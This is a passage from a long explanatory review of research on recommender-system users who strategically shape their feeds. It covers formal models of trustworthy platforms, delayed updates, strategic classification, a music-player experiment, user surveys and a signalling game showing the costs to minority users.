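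To pass as a horror fan again, she would also have to click about 70 percent of the time on horror films she dislikes, and her payoff would drop to about 0.15. She does better by clicking honestly. The platform's payoff then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and hers falls too. Her trick worked only because the platform couldn't tell a picky viewer from a keen horror fan. The longer list let the platform distinguish the two, which removed her only way to signal that she wanted horror.

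The general proof uses an even simpler case, in which the platform starts with a single model. It can't learn anything from the user, so she behaves naturally, and the feed happens to suit her. The platform then adds a model that fits her natural behaviour better but would give her a feed she hates. She has to behave unnaturally to avoid that feed, and the platform earns less as a result. Cen and colleagues call this example "rather contrived" but argue that the principle behind it is general.

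Like the results on new algorithms, these are existence proofs. They show that a platform can't assume that strategic users' data will remain reliable under a new algorithm, or that a better model will benefit it. They don't show how often or how badly either assumption fails on a real service. A platform could also try the new algorithm on some of its users and count their clicks, but the count would mean little until those users had noticed the change and adapted to it.

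### Hidden signals and partial knowledge

A platform that no longer trusts its users' clicks and likes can look for a signal that users aren't deliberately controlling. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, most platforms already rely on implicit signals, including purchase histories and search patterns. Cen and colleagues imagine that Facebook notices people rationing their likes and starts to track how long they pause on each post. People have no reason to fake their pauses as long as they don't know about the tracking.

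Once Facebook users find out that their scrolling shapes their feeds, they start to manage it as well. Facebook then has to respond again, as Cen and colleagues put it, and each round reduces trust. TikTok users have already changed how they scroll after learning that it affects what they see.

A hidden signal depends on users not knowing about it, but Cen and colleagues assume in their model that users know the platform's algorithm and its list of models perfectly. They admit that this is a strong assumption. They say that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects worse, but leave that case to future work.

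The film example suggests that the benefit of holding back a click depends on whether the user knows how it will affect her feed. Suppose the user who likes three horror films and one comedy knows that clicking on one of them makes her feed worse, but not which one, because she doesn't know how the platform sorts films. If she ignores the comedy, she gets 0.75. If she ignores a horror film instead, the platform still records clicks in both categories, the feed stays uniform, and she gets only 0.375. A random guess is right one time in four and gives her 0.47 on average, which is worse than the 0.5 she gets from honest clicking. Holding back is better than honest clicking only if she has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the right film to ignore.

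Ignorance can therefore make strategic behaviour rarer. But it also removes the guarantee that the platform gains from such behaviour, because when a user guesses wrong, the platform loses as many clicks as she does. Her behaviour also becomes harder to interpret, since it now reflects her guesses as well as her tastes.

The best evidence on partial knowledge comes from strategic classification, the study of people who change what a decision rule can observe about them, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards. Most of this research once assumed that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption. It points out that secrecy encourages people to work out the rule themselves, as German volunteers did when they pooled their data to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit score.

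They define the price of opacity as

$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f),$$

where $f$ is the firm's rule, $\hat f$ is the applicants' estimate of it, and $\text{err}$ is the firm's error rate when it applies the first rule to people who are responding to the second. A small mistake in $\hat f$ can have a large effect. Suppose that a bank approves scores of 700 and above, but applicants think the cut-off is 690. The two rules disagree only about people who score between 690 and 700. But everyone who would have worked their way up to 700 now stops at 690, and the bank rejects them all. If many of them would have repaid their loans, the bank loses too.

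Ghalme and colleagues found, both in theory and in experiments with a large set of loan requests, that keeping a decision rule secret could make it much less accurate, although in some cases secrecy improves accuracy. Secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes other models of partial knowledge, in which people see a distorted version of the rule or a sample of past decisions, perhaps only those about people like themselves. Someone who learns about TikTok's algorithm from her friends is in much the same position.

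A firm can also choose how much of its decision rule to reveal. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a firm that publishes a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. Their example is an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, so candidates have to prepare for both. They assume that people guard against the worst case and change their behaviour only if the change would benefit them under every rule in the set. The firm's accuracy is generally highest at a level of ambiguity between full secrecy and full disclosure.

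Under this kind of ambiguity, the user who doesn't know which favourite to ignore would click on all four, since that guarantees her 0.5. The platform would get accurate data, but both sides would lose the extra 0.25 that a well-informed user could have gained for them. Lenders want to suppress strategic behaviour because it usually works against them, but a platform has less reason to do so when its interests roughly match its users'.

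### Delayed updates

Another remedy is to make the platform slower to act on what it learns. For the cat viewer with a discount factor $g$ of 0.9, watching a cat video was worth 1 now and cost her 0.3 on every later video. If the first video affected is the $D$th one after it, skipping gains her

$$0.3\,(g^{D}+g^{D+1}+\dots)=\frac{0.3\,g^{D}}{1-g}.$$

When the feed reacts at once, $D=1$ and the gain is 2.7, so she skips the video. When $D=11$, the gain is 0.94, which is less than the 1 she gives up by skipping, so she watches it and the platform learns that she likes cats.

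Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this idea into a general method. They study a leader who learns from a follower over many rounds while the follower discounts the future. With payoffs between 0 and 1 in each round, everything from $D$ rounds ahead onwards is worth at most $g^{D}/(1-g)$ to the follower today. She will therefore never sacrifice more than a small amount $\delta$ in any round if the leader waits for

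$$D=\left\lceil \frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta(1-g)}\right\rceil$$

rounds before using her response. For $g=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$ the delay is 47 rounds. For $g=0.99$, an effective horizon of 100 rounds instead of 10, it is 691.

The follower may still shade her behaviour by up to $\delta$, so the leader needs a learning method that tolerates small distortions. The delay also slows the leader's learning. The simplest way to add it is to run $D$ copies of the learning method in turn, each using only every $D$th round, but this can multiply the leader's losses by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce these losses in several settings by having the leader plan its choices in batches. They apply this to security patrols, pricing, strategic classification and finite games in general. They don't study feeds, where a recommender that ignored the last 47 videos would also be slow to adjust when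 someone moved on from cats to football.

The film viewer would still ignore the comedy if the platform waited a month before using each click, because the viewer cares only about the eventual feed and the platform would end up with the same models.

In a repeated auction, a seller posts a price in each round, and a buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer may refuse a price she would be willing to pay, hoping the seller will lower it. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that if she doesn't discount the future, the seller can't profit from anything it learns about her. She would answer honestly if the seller picked prices at random, because her answers wouldn't affect later prices, but she changes her answers once the seller uses them to set prices.

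When the buyer does discount future gains, each lie costs her something now for a later gain that she values less. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that the seller can therefore limit how often she lies by setting prices at random, because few of them will fall close enough to her true value for a lie to cost her little. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the seller's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$ if the buyer doesn't discount, whatever the algorithm. If she does, the best algorithm's loss grows only in proportion to $\log\log T$, which is about 2.6 for a million rounds.

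These buyers add up their gains over a fixed number of rounds, while Cen and colleagues' users look only at the eventual outcome, so the results don't transfer exactly. Even with impatient users, a delay would work only on those who knew about it, because someone who thinks the feed reacts at once will skip the cat video however long the platform really waits.

### Trustworthy algorithms

A platform could accept that people plan ahead and try to correct for it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated how hard it is for people to manipulate different behaviours and designed decision rules that account for this, even when the rules are fully public. These rules did better than standard ones in a large field experiment in Kenya. Cen and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for something as complex as a social media feed. Users want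 different things, whereas loan applicants all want the loan. Users can also respond to a post in many ways, and the number of possible feeds is enormous.

Cen and colleagues would rather remove the reason to plan. Write $W(q)$ for the user's long-run payoff from strategy $q$, in the worst case and after effort. They call a platform $\kappa$-trustworthy for her if

$$W(q^{\text{naive}})\ \ge\ W(q)\ \text{ for every } q, \qquad\text{and}\qquad W(q^{\text{naive}})\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

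The first condition is that the user can't do better than to behave naively. Her data then look as if they satisfy the exogeneity assumption, and the platform can safely use them to plan changes. The second condition is that she gets at least some minimum benefit from the platform. Without it, a platform that recommended only videos everybody hates would count as trustworthy, because a user's best response would be to ignore them, which is also her honest response. A platform can be trustworthy for one user and not for another, depending on how well it caters to each.

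The original film service fails the first condition, because the user gets 0.5 by clicking honestly and 0.75 by planning. It would meet the condition if "horror only" gave a comedy a 1 percent chance of a click instead of none, and "comedy only" did the same for horror films. Of the four comedies, the honest user clicks on one and ignores three. The click favours "everything" over "horror only" by 99 to 1, but each of the three ignored comedies favours "horror only" by 99 to 1. The platform therefore settles on "horror only", and she gets just under 0.75 by clicking honestly. She no longer has a reason to hide that she likes the comedy, because that incentive came entirely from a model in which one unexpected click was conclusive.

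A platform can meet the first condition without making anyone better off. The service with the "half of everything" model meets it for the viewer who likes two horror films and one comedy. Before the addition, she planned ahead and got 0.5; now she clicks honestly and gets 0.375. By the formal definition, the platform became 0.375-trustworthy by making its service worse for her and less profitable for itself. A company that checked only whether its users had stopped planning would count this as a success, so the level of $\kappa$ matters at least as much as the incentive to be honest.

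Cen and colleagues give several reasons why people might have to plan. The platform's models may not fit them, as in the film example. The algorithm may overreact, as the cat viewer fears. Or a person may have moods that the platform can't observe. For example, someone may want junk videos at some times and healthy ones at others, and a platform that can only classify her as wanting one or the other may do so wrongly. Some people reportedly keep two YouTube accounts for this reason.

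Cen and colleagues recommend that platforms offer a choice of algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds, and give people easy ways to report bad recommendations. A viewer with changing moods could then pick the feed that suits her, and complaints would help the platform identify users its models fit badly. Both ideas are sensible, but the case for them is informal and untested. Both also give people new signals to use strategically. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song he or she hated was already doing this with a feedback button, and people would have a reason to do the same with their choice of feed if the platform learned from it.

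Their definition also leaves out perception, as they acknowledge. It describes how well the platform serves a user who knows the algorithm. Whether real users then stop acting strategically depends on whether they realise that the platform serves them well. The group's later music-player experiment found that people act on how they believe the algorithm will use their behaviour. A viewer who wrongly thinks that watching one cat video will fill her feed with them will keep scrolling past cat videos, even on a highly trustworthy platform.

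## Experiments and surveys on whether people adapt to the algorithm

The models described so far assume that users plan ahead, but they can't show that real people do. The best laboratory evidence comes from a music player that Cen and colleagues built for their 2024 paper. People who used it responded to songs differently when they were told something new about the algorithm, although the reason is less clear. Surveys and interviews suggest that many people also try to steer their real feeds. Estimates range from 20 percent to about 60 percent of users, depending mostly on what the researchers count.

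### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip, restart or scroll through each song. The songs came at random from a bank of 196 chart songs in 16 genres. Participants' actions did not affect what played next, so any systematic difference between groups came from the instructions.

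The researchers varied what participants were told before each of two sessions, which made six groups. Before the first session, half of the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then had a warm-up session, in which they were asked to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, a third of the participants learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another third learned that it would give more weight to dwell time, and the rest learned nothing new. In the formal model, a naive user would ignore this information, while a strategic user would care about both how the algorithm works and whether they would get recommendations.

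In the second session, the group that had heard about likes pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that had heard about dwell time. The average for the group without new information was between the two. The table shows how much each message changed behaviour, averaged over the other messages.

| Measure | Promise of recommendations | News about likes | News about dwell time |
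|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +3.6 | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Skips within five seconds | +3.0 | not significant | not significant |
| Other clicks on the player | +6.9 | not significant | not significant |
| Average dwell time (log scale) | −0.2 | not significant | not significant |
| Spread of dwell times (log scale) | −0.3 | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) |

The promise of recommendations had the widest effects. People who expected recommendations used every control more and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were sifting through songs to give the algorithm more feedback instead of enjoying the ones they liked. People who skip faster also hear more songs and so have more chances to press a button, but the researchers report reaching the same conclusions when they counted presses per song.

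The effects on dwell time were weaker than one might expect. Someone who thinks the algorithm tracks listening time should linger on songs she wants more of and cut the others short, which would spread out her dwell times. The spread increased in the dwell-time group and decreased in the likes group, but neither change was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The two kinds of message had no significant interaction on any measure, which is harder to reconcile with strategic behavior. A strategic user cares what the algorithm tracks only because it affects what she will get later, so in theory news about likes should have affected only people who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that people already believed, from using other music services, that likes count for more than listening time, and acted on this belief whenever they expected recommendations.

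The experiment was also too small to settle this point. The effects of the news on likes and dislikes have standard errors of about 0.7, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.4 for the difference between the two halves of the sample. If the promise of recommendations had made a difference of two button presses, the experiment would probably have missed it. But the lack of an interaction leaves open the possibility that people responded to the news for some reason other than getting better songs.

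An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues, which was online by April 2024 and has David Rand as an additional author, gives slightly different numbers. In that draft, the promise of recommendations added 3.8 likes and dislikes, 3.1 fast skips and 5.9 clicks. The click figures aren't comparable between versions because only the draft counted likes and dislikes as clicks. News about the algorithm also significantly changed the number of clicks in the draft but not in the later version, so that effect probably consisted largely of likes and dislikes.

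### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. A participant who reads that the algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't be the main explanation for their results. Their arguments are stronger for the effect of promising participants recommendations than for the effect of telling them about the algorithm.

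Each participant read only one description of the study's purpose, and neither description revealed which actions the algorithm tracked. Participants would have struggled to guess that the researchers expected more fast skips or more clicks on the pause button, which makes the promise of recommendations the most convincing part of the experiment. But the description that made this promise also differed from the other by inviting people to test a new product that would learn about them personally, and some may have pressed more buttons out of curiosity or diligence. The reward was also small. According to the earlier draft, participants got three recommended songs and then had to comment on them.

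Cen and colleagues also point out that telling participants about one signal changed how they used the other. People who heard about dwell time used the like and dislike buttons less, and people who heard about likes varied their dwell time less. The second effect was not statistically significant, although Cen and colleagues treat it as significant in their discussion. The drop in button use is a solid finding, but it could also have come from participants trying to please the researchers. A participant told that listening time now matters more might concentrate on that and neglect the buttons.

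The researchers also doubt that a demand effect would differ by age like this: the promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, and older participants only 1.3 more. But this was the only clearly significant age difference they report, both age groups pressed "like" and "dislike" more often, and younger and older people might well try to help the researchers in different ways. The comparison by music habits is more persuasive. The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used services like Spotify more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among everyone else. A strategic account predicts this, since frequent listeners presumably have more use for good recommendations, though they may also just be more comfortable with the buttons.

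Demand effects therefore probably don't explain everything, but they could explain a fair amount of the response to the news about likes and dwell time. Even a purely strategic response needn't mislead the algorithm, since someone who presses "like" on more of the songs she enjoys gives it a fuller picture of her tastes. The researchers didn't know which songs each participant really enjoyed, so they couldn't count false likes. Pressing a button also takes almost no effort, whereas the cat viewer gives up a video she would have enjoyed.

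Experiments outside recommendation show that some people will give up money to teach an algorithm to be fair. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes five experiments by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis, each with 200 to 300 participants. The participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI to make such proposals became more likely to refuse unfair ones, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves.

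This might help explain the missing interaction. The music listeners who expected no recommendations thought they were helping to show what people in general like, and they may have wanted their opinions to count. In that case, they learned how to do this from the information about likes. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes intuitive changes of behaviour, which follow social norms, from deliberate ones, which aim at personal gain. The strategic user in the formal models makes only deliberate changes. The exogeneity assumption fails for both kinds, because people's responses depend on how they think the algorithm will use those responses.

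### How many people steer their real feeds

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it on the services they normally use. According to the abstract, nearly half reported doing so. That figure comes from ChatGPT, which classified the written answers in ten separate sessions and counted an average of 47 percent as definitely strategic. The counts varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, even though the answers were the same.

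The researchers had classified the answers by hand for the earlier draft, with quite different results. They counted 20 percent as definitely strategic, 42 percent as not strategic and 38 percent as unclear. For example, they couldn't tell whether someone who "likes" songs to express approval to the algorithm is being naive or strategic. The hand count is probably the better guide, although its standard was strict. A person counted as strategic only if she made clear both that she anticipated an effect on later recommendations and that she changed her behaviour because of it. Even if every unclear answer came from a strategic user, the strategic share would be 58 percent.

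The figures above one half come from a different question, about whether participants had changed their behaviour between the listening sessions. In the draft, 60 percent of people who expected recommendations reported a change, compared with 41 percent of the others. In the published version, 53 percent of participants said that they probably or definitely had changed, and the difference between the groups is reversed. People who expected recommendations were 7 points less likely to report a change, though this difference was not significant. The question is a poor measure of strategic behaviour. Some people reported a change even though they had received neither news nor a promise, perhaps because they were getting used to the player, and anyone who was strategic from the start would have had no change to report.

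Haupt and colleagues had asked similar questions about TikTok in December 2022 and January 2023. They recruited American users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed 100 complete responses out of 118. About 60 percent of respondents said they tried to influence their future feed. The most common method was deliberately watching the kind of content they wanted more of (21 percent), followed by likes, follows and other explicit signals (17 percent). A few watched things they didn't like. One person whose feed had become too dark would "like" animal videos and comedy for a while to lighten it.

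*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares people's answers with those of language models imitating them, includes a larger and more recent survey. This preregistered study had 591 participants, of whom 234 answered questions about TikTok and 392 about Netflix. The models' answers described much more strategic behaviour than the people's answers did, which is a reason not to use models as a substitute for a survey.

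| Survey | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, by hand | Written answers that clearly describe strategic behaviour | 20% |
| Cen and colleagues, by ChatGPT | The same | 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Doing anything to influence the TikTok feed | about 60% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Rating items to see more or fewer like them | 53% (TikTok), 54% (Netflix) |
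| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Scrolling past unwanted items faster than usual, or changing other behaviour | 51% (TikTok), 31% (Netflix) |

Most of the higher figures include behaviour that platforms invite. Someone who gives a film a thumbs-down so that Netflix will show her fewer like it fits the definition of a strategic user, but she is using the button as intended and isn't misleading anyone. Awareness is also much more common than action, so many people who know how the feed works don't try to steer it. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 90 percent of TikTok users and 93 percent of Netflix users knew that the platform bases recommendations on their past behaviour.

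Haupt and colleagues asked about a private mode in which TikTok would not record what people watched. This is the best question for finding out how many people go without something for the sake of their feed, because anyone who would watch more in that mode must be holding back when TikTok keeps a record. Consumption distortion is the gap between what a person consumes and what they would consume if it had no effect on later recommendations.

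About 30 percent of respondents said they would widen their viewing. Ten would watch things they didn't want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos, which is more about privacy. Nine would watch things they now avoid because they might clog the feed, and another nine would explore new kinds of content. So perhaps 18 people in 100 were limiting what they watched because of how it might affect their feed, far fewer than the 60 who said they tried to influence it. Most respondents expected to watch the same things as before, including 14 who mentioned that the mode would give them less personalised content.

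All of these are answers to questions, not observations of behaviour. The music-player, TikTok and *Digital Twins* studies also recruited from websites that pay people to take part in studies or do other online tasks, and these people may well know more about algorithms than the average user. The question about "talking" to an algorithm gave two examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to remember doing something similar.

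### What people believe about the algorithm

Participants in the experiment were told what the algorithm tracked, whereas real users have to rely on folk theories. An earlier study by Klug and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that TikTok users often think the algorithm chooses videos based on engagement, time of posting and number of hashtags. These theories change as people gain experience with a platform, and they affect which signals people try to use.

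Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms between December 2022 and April 2023, most of them aged 18 to 25. Twenty-one marked posts as "not interested", 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 19 ran searches to change what the platform recommended. Fourteen clicked on posts to get more like them, and 12 stopped using a platform for a while or switched to another. Only four lingered on posts on purpose, and only two used likes to shape their recommendations. One person talked near the phone, believing the platform was listening. The music player measured likes, skips and clicks, so it would have missed several of these methods, including searching and leaving.

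People also had reasons for choosing one signal over another. One interviewee swiped past posts that didn't interest her but avoided the "not interested" button, because she thought that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. Another believed that the platform responds to "not interested" by showing slightly less of something to see whether the user notices, and that she therefore has to keep giving the same feedback.

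Some people in the survey by Cen and colleagues went further. One tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by clicking "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they liked, and by leaving videos playing in an empty room. They used the subscriptions page to find videos worth watching. Others kept several accounts, used private browsing, or worried when a friend with different tastes wanted to look something up on their phone. Someone who wanted advertisements for a product would search for it on Google and wait for them to appear.

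Haupt and colleagues tested which connections people expect the algorithm to make by asking respondents which videos they would watch if they wanted more sport in their feed. Most chose videos about beard trimming and weight loss. To see less make-up, they chose American football and weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by whether the content was traditionally for men or for women, about 20 percent by other stereotypes, and only about 10 percent by similarity of content. Respondents seemed to think that the algorithm sorts people into groups, roughly as collaborative filtering does, and that they could get sports videos by looking like the kind of person who watches sport.

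People's aims also vary. The Reuters Institute points out that many of the worst fears about echo chambers assume a passive and credulous public. According to Nieman Lab (2023), the institute's survey found that people who follow, mute or block accounts to change the news they see mainly want it to be more reliable, less toxic or more diverse, and care less about making it more fun or interesting. A platform that treated these actions as requests for more engaging news would misunderstand what these users want.

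### The sceptical view

Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research wrote in 2023 that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". The disagreement is partly over the word "strategic", which they use more narrowly than most researchers. They could accept most of the behaviour in the experiment and the surveys without calling it strategic.

They also have substantive reasons, though these are predictions, because the paper sets out a research agenda and offers no data on how users behave. They think ordinary users understand too little of the whole system, including its creators, advertisers and other users, to work out the best response to it. They expect strategic behaviour to be mostly friendly, as when fans try to promote a favourite musician. They also think users would have less reason to manipulate recommenders that let people state and discuss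 their preferences directly.

The evidence since then counts against the idea that strategic behaviour, in the broader sense, hardly exists, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is common in daily use. The surveys asked people whether they ever do certain things, while Boutilier and colleagues were describing what users do most of the time. Someone who skips a video for strategic reasons once a month would answer yes to most of the survey questions, yet Boutilier and colleagues would be right about nearly all of her clicks. No study so far has measured what share of people's clicks, likes and skips is strategic. This share matters more to a platform than the number of people who have ever acted strategically, because its algorithm learns from all their responses.

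The sceptics are also right that few users can work out a best response to the real algorithm, but people can be strategic without being good at it. The respondents who would watch beard-trimming videos to be shown more sport have a theory of how the algorithm works and a plan based on it, though both may be wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because it measured averages. A few people who changed a lot could produce the same average as many who changed a little, although Cen and colleagues report that the effects weren't confined to the most active participants. They expect to find more strategic behaviour on TikTok, where people are more aware of the algorithm, and call for field experiments.

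### Whether it works, and whether anyone resists

None of these studies tested whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations. The music player experiment couldn't test this because its songs were random. Participants who expected recommendations received three and gave their opinions of them, but according to the earlier draft, the researchers included this step only to keep their promise and didn't analyse the answers.

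Users give mixed reports on whether such tactics work. One person interviewed by Li and colleagues said that swiping past was the quickest way to deal with unwanted videos, and that the platform learned from it. Another, who had searched many times for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, moved on to a different series and searched for that instead, but the platform kept recommending *Haikyuu!!*. A TikTok user surveyed by Haupt and colleagues described clicking on a video, leaving, clicking on it again and then searching for the topic, and added, "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to."

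There is even less evidence on whether people act to keep a recommender from changing their preferences. Theorists have modelled such users. For example, in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that users sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their opinions. None of the surveys or experiments described here tested whether people do this.

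The closest real cases are in the interviews by Li and colleagues. Some of the 12 people who took breaks from a platform or switched to another wanted to avoid depending too much on its feed. The three who had turned off personalisation on Xiaohongshu all turned it back on because the non-personalised feed was less relevant and less engaging. One said his view of personalisation had changed and he now appreciated the time it saved.

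A participant in the music-player study said that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow". But that person wanted a feed that left room for new tastes and was not trying to keep the old ones. A survey could easily ask whether people ever avoid something they would enjoy for fear of coming to like it too much. An experiment would be harder, since ten minutes of random songs are unlikely to change anyone's taste in music.

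## Standing out from other users: signalling and its cost to minorities

Many TikTok users whom Haupt and colleagues surveyed thought the algorithm sorts people into groups, and they chose videos to make themselves look like members of the right one. Unlike the film service in Cen and colleagues' model, a platform that infers such groups from its own data interprets each person's behaviour in light of everyone else's.

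Haupt and colleagues modelled this problem as a game in the same 2023 paper. Users in the game exaggerate how much they differ from other groups, and this can leave them worse off even though the platform's goals match theirs exactly.

### How the signalling game works

The platform first commits to a rule that turns a user's viewing record into a recommendation. The user knows this rule when she plans what to watch. During the cold start, the platform shows her a random mix of content types, and she watches some of it according to her plan. She can't revise the plan halfway because, in this model, she doesn't remember what she has already watched. After the cold start, the platform applies its rule to her record and shows her one type of content from then on.

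Let $\theta_j$ be the share of type-$j$ videos that she likes, $a_j$ the share that she plans to watch, and $p_j$ the share of the cold start that consists of type $j$. Watching a video she likes is worth 1, watching one she dislikes is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. She watches the ones she likes first, so her expected payoff from the cold start is

$$\sum_j p_j\,\big(2\min\{\theta_j,a_j\}-a_j\big).$$

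This is highest when $a_j=\theta_j$ for every type, meaning she watches everything she likes and nothing else. If the platform then recommends type $x$, she gets a further $\frac{g}{1-g}\,\theta_x$, where $g$ is her discount factor.

The platform sees only a noisy version of her plan. The number of type-$j$ videos she watches follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with mean $p_ja_j$, so she watches none with probability $e^{-p_ja_j}$. The platform gets little data, since even someone who planned to watch everything would watch only one video on average.

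Economists call this a signalling game. In most such games, the sender and the receiver want different things. A job applicant, for example, may want to seem more able than she is. Here the platform and the user have the same payoff. Haupt and colleagues compare their set-up to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person teaches a machine her goals through her actions. When one person teaches one machine, exaggeration can be good teaching. In their game, many users teach the same platform, which uses what it learns from some of them to interpret the others.

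If the platform knows the true distribution of tastes and expects users to plan ahead, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If it takes their behaviour at face value, the result is what Haupt and colleagues call a naive platform equilibrium. Total welfare is never lower in the Stackelberg equilibrium than in the naive one, because the platform could always commit to the naive platform's rule.

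A platform can't easily learn the true distribution of tastes, because most of the data it could use already reflect users' strategies. Haupt and colleagues see explicit feedback as a partial solution, because a user can press "not interested" without giving up a video she would enjoy.

### Why users exaggerate

Haupt and colleagues prove that it can't be an equilibrium for everyone to watch exactly what they like if the platform is naive and users are patient enough. They assume that the platform recommends at least two types of content, that nobody is indifferent between those types, and that everyone likes some but not all of the content of each type.

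The proof looks for a user who has a reason to deviate. Since recommendations depend on the record, there is some type of content $j$ that makes the platform less likely to recommend a certain user's favourite when she watches it. If she stops watching type $j$, she loses at most $\theta_j$ now and gains some constant amount $C$ in every later period. Skipping is worthwhile if

$$\frac{C\,g}{1-g}>\theta_j,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad g>\frac{\theta_j}{C+\theta_j}.$$

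With invented values of 0.5 for $\theta_j$ and 0.1 for $C$, she skips once $g$ passes 0.83, an effective horizon of six periods.

This user's calculation is similar to the cat viewer's, but she skips a video because of the sort of person who usually watches it, not to avoid a feed full of cats. With two groups, she gets better recommendations by watching less of what the other group watches more, or more of what her own group watches more. The theorem doesn't imply that everyone does this, because for some people the videos they would give up are worth more than the better recommendations.

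### A minority that skips videos it likes

Haupt and colleagues illustrate the cost to minorities with an example that doesn't work as printed. Its formula makes the "minority" 56 to 58 percent of the population, and it has minority users watching minority videos they dislike, although this gains them nothing under the platform's rule. The following example corrects both errors.

Minority users make up 45 percent of the population. The cold start contains equal amounts of three types of content, and the groups like these shares of each:

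| Group | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Minority | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The future has a weight $g/(1-g)$ of 1.8, so the discount factor $g$ is about 0.64. Suppose minority users skip all mainstream videos and everyone otherwise watches what they like.

A naive platform can tell which group most users belong to once they have watched something. Only minority users watch minority content, and only majority users watch majority content. In the platform's data, only majority users watch mainstream content too, so it treats a mainstream view as a sign of the majority. Users in either group may have an empty record, with probability $e^{-0.3}$, or 74 percent, for a minority user and $e^{-0.633}$, or 53 percent, for a majority user. Minority users with empty records make up 33.3 percent of all users, and majority users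 with empty records make up 29.2 percent. Minority content would please nine-tenths of the former group, or 30.0 percent of all users, while majority content would please all of the latter, or 29.2 percent. The platform therefore shows minority content to anyone with an empty record.

Now take a minority user who is thinking of watching the mainstream videos she likes. They would add $0.9/3=0.300$ to her payoff in the cold start. The danger is that she happens to watch a mainstream video and no minority video, so that the platform takes her for a majority user. The probability of this is

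$$e^{-0.3}\,(1-e^{-0.3})=0.192.$$

She would then get majority content, which she never likes, and lose $0.9\times1.8=1.62$. Her expected loss is $0.192\times1.62=0.311$, slightly more than the 0.300 she would gain, so she skips. Watching only some of the mainstream videos she likes is also worse than skipping them all.

Majority users have no reason to change their behaviour, so the situation is an equilibrium. They could reduce their risk of an empty record by watching mainstream videos they dislike, but they would lose slightly more than they gained. The platform infers that minority users dislike mainstream content, although they like 90 percent of it.

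A minority user gets 0.3 from the cold start and 1.62 afterwards, a total of 1.92. A majority user gets 0.633 from the cold start. Afterwards the platform recommends the right content only if her record isn't empty, which adds $1.8\times0.469=0.845$, for a total of 1.48. Both would do better if the platform ignored their records and showed everyone mainstream content. Nobody would then have a reason to skip anything, so the minority user would get $0.6+1.62=2.22$ and the majority user $0.633+1.62=2.25$.

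### How one member's distortion affects the rest

The same example has a second, better equilibrium. If all minority users watch the mainstream videos they like, the platform learns that both groups like them, and it can show mainstream content to anyone whose group it can't identify. A minority user then no longer risks anything by watching mainstream videos.

| Behaviour of minority users | Minority user's payoff | Majority user's payoff |
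|---|---|---|
| All skip mainstream content | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| One watches it while the others skip | 1.91 (for that one) | 1.48 |
| All watch it | 2.22 | 2.30 |

No single minority user contributes enough data to change the platform's estimate of the group. If the others are skipping, her best choice is to skip too, although they would all be better off if they all stopped skipping. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) examines a different kind of coordination, in which majority users give higher ratings to items that the minority prefers.

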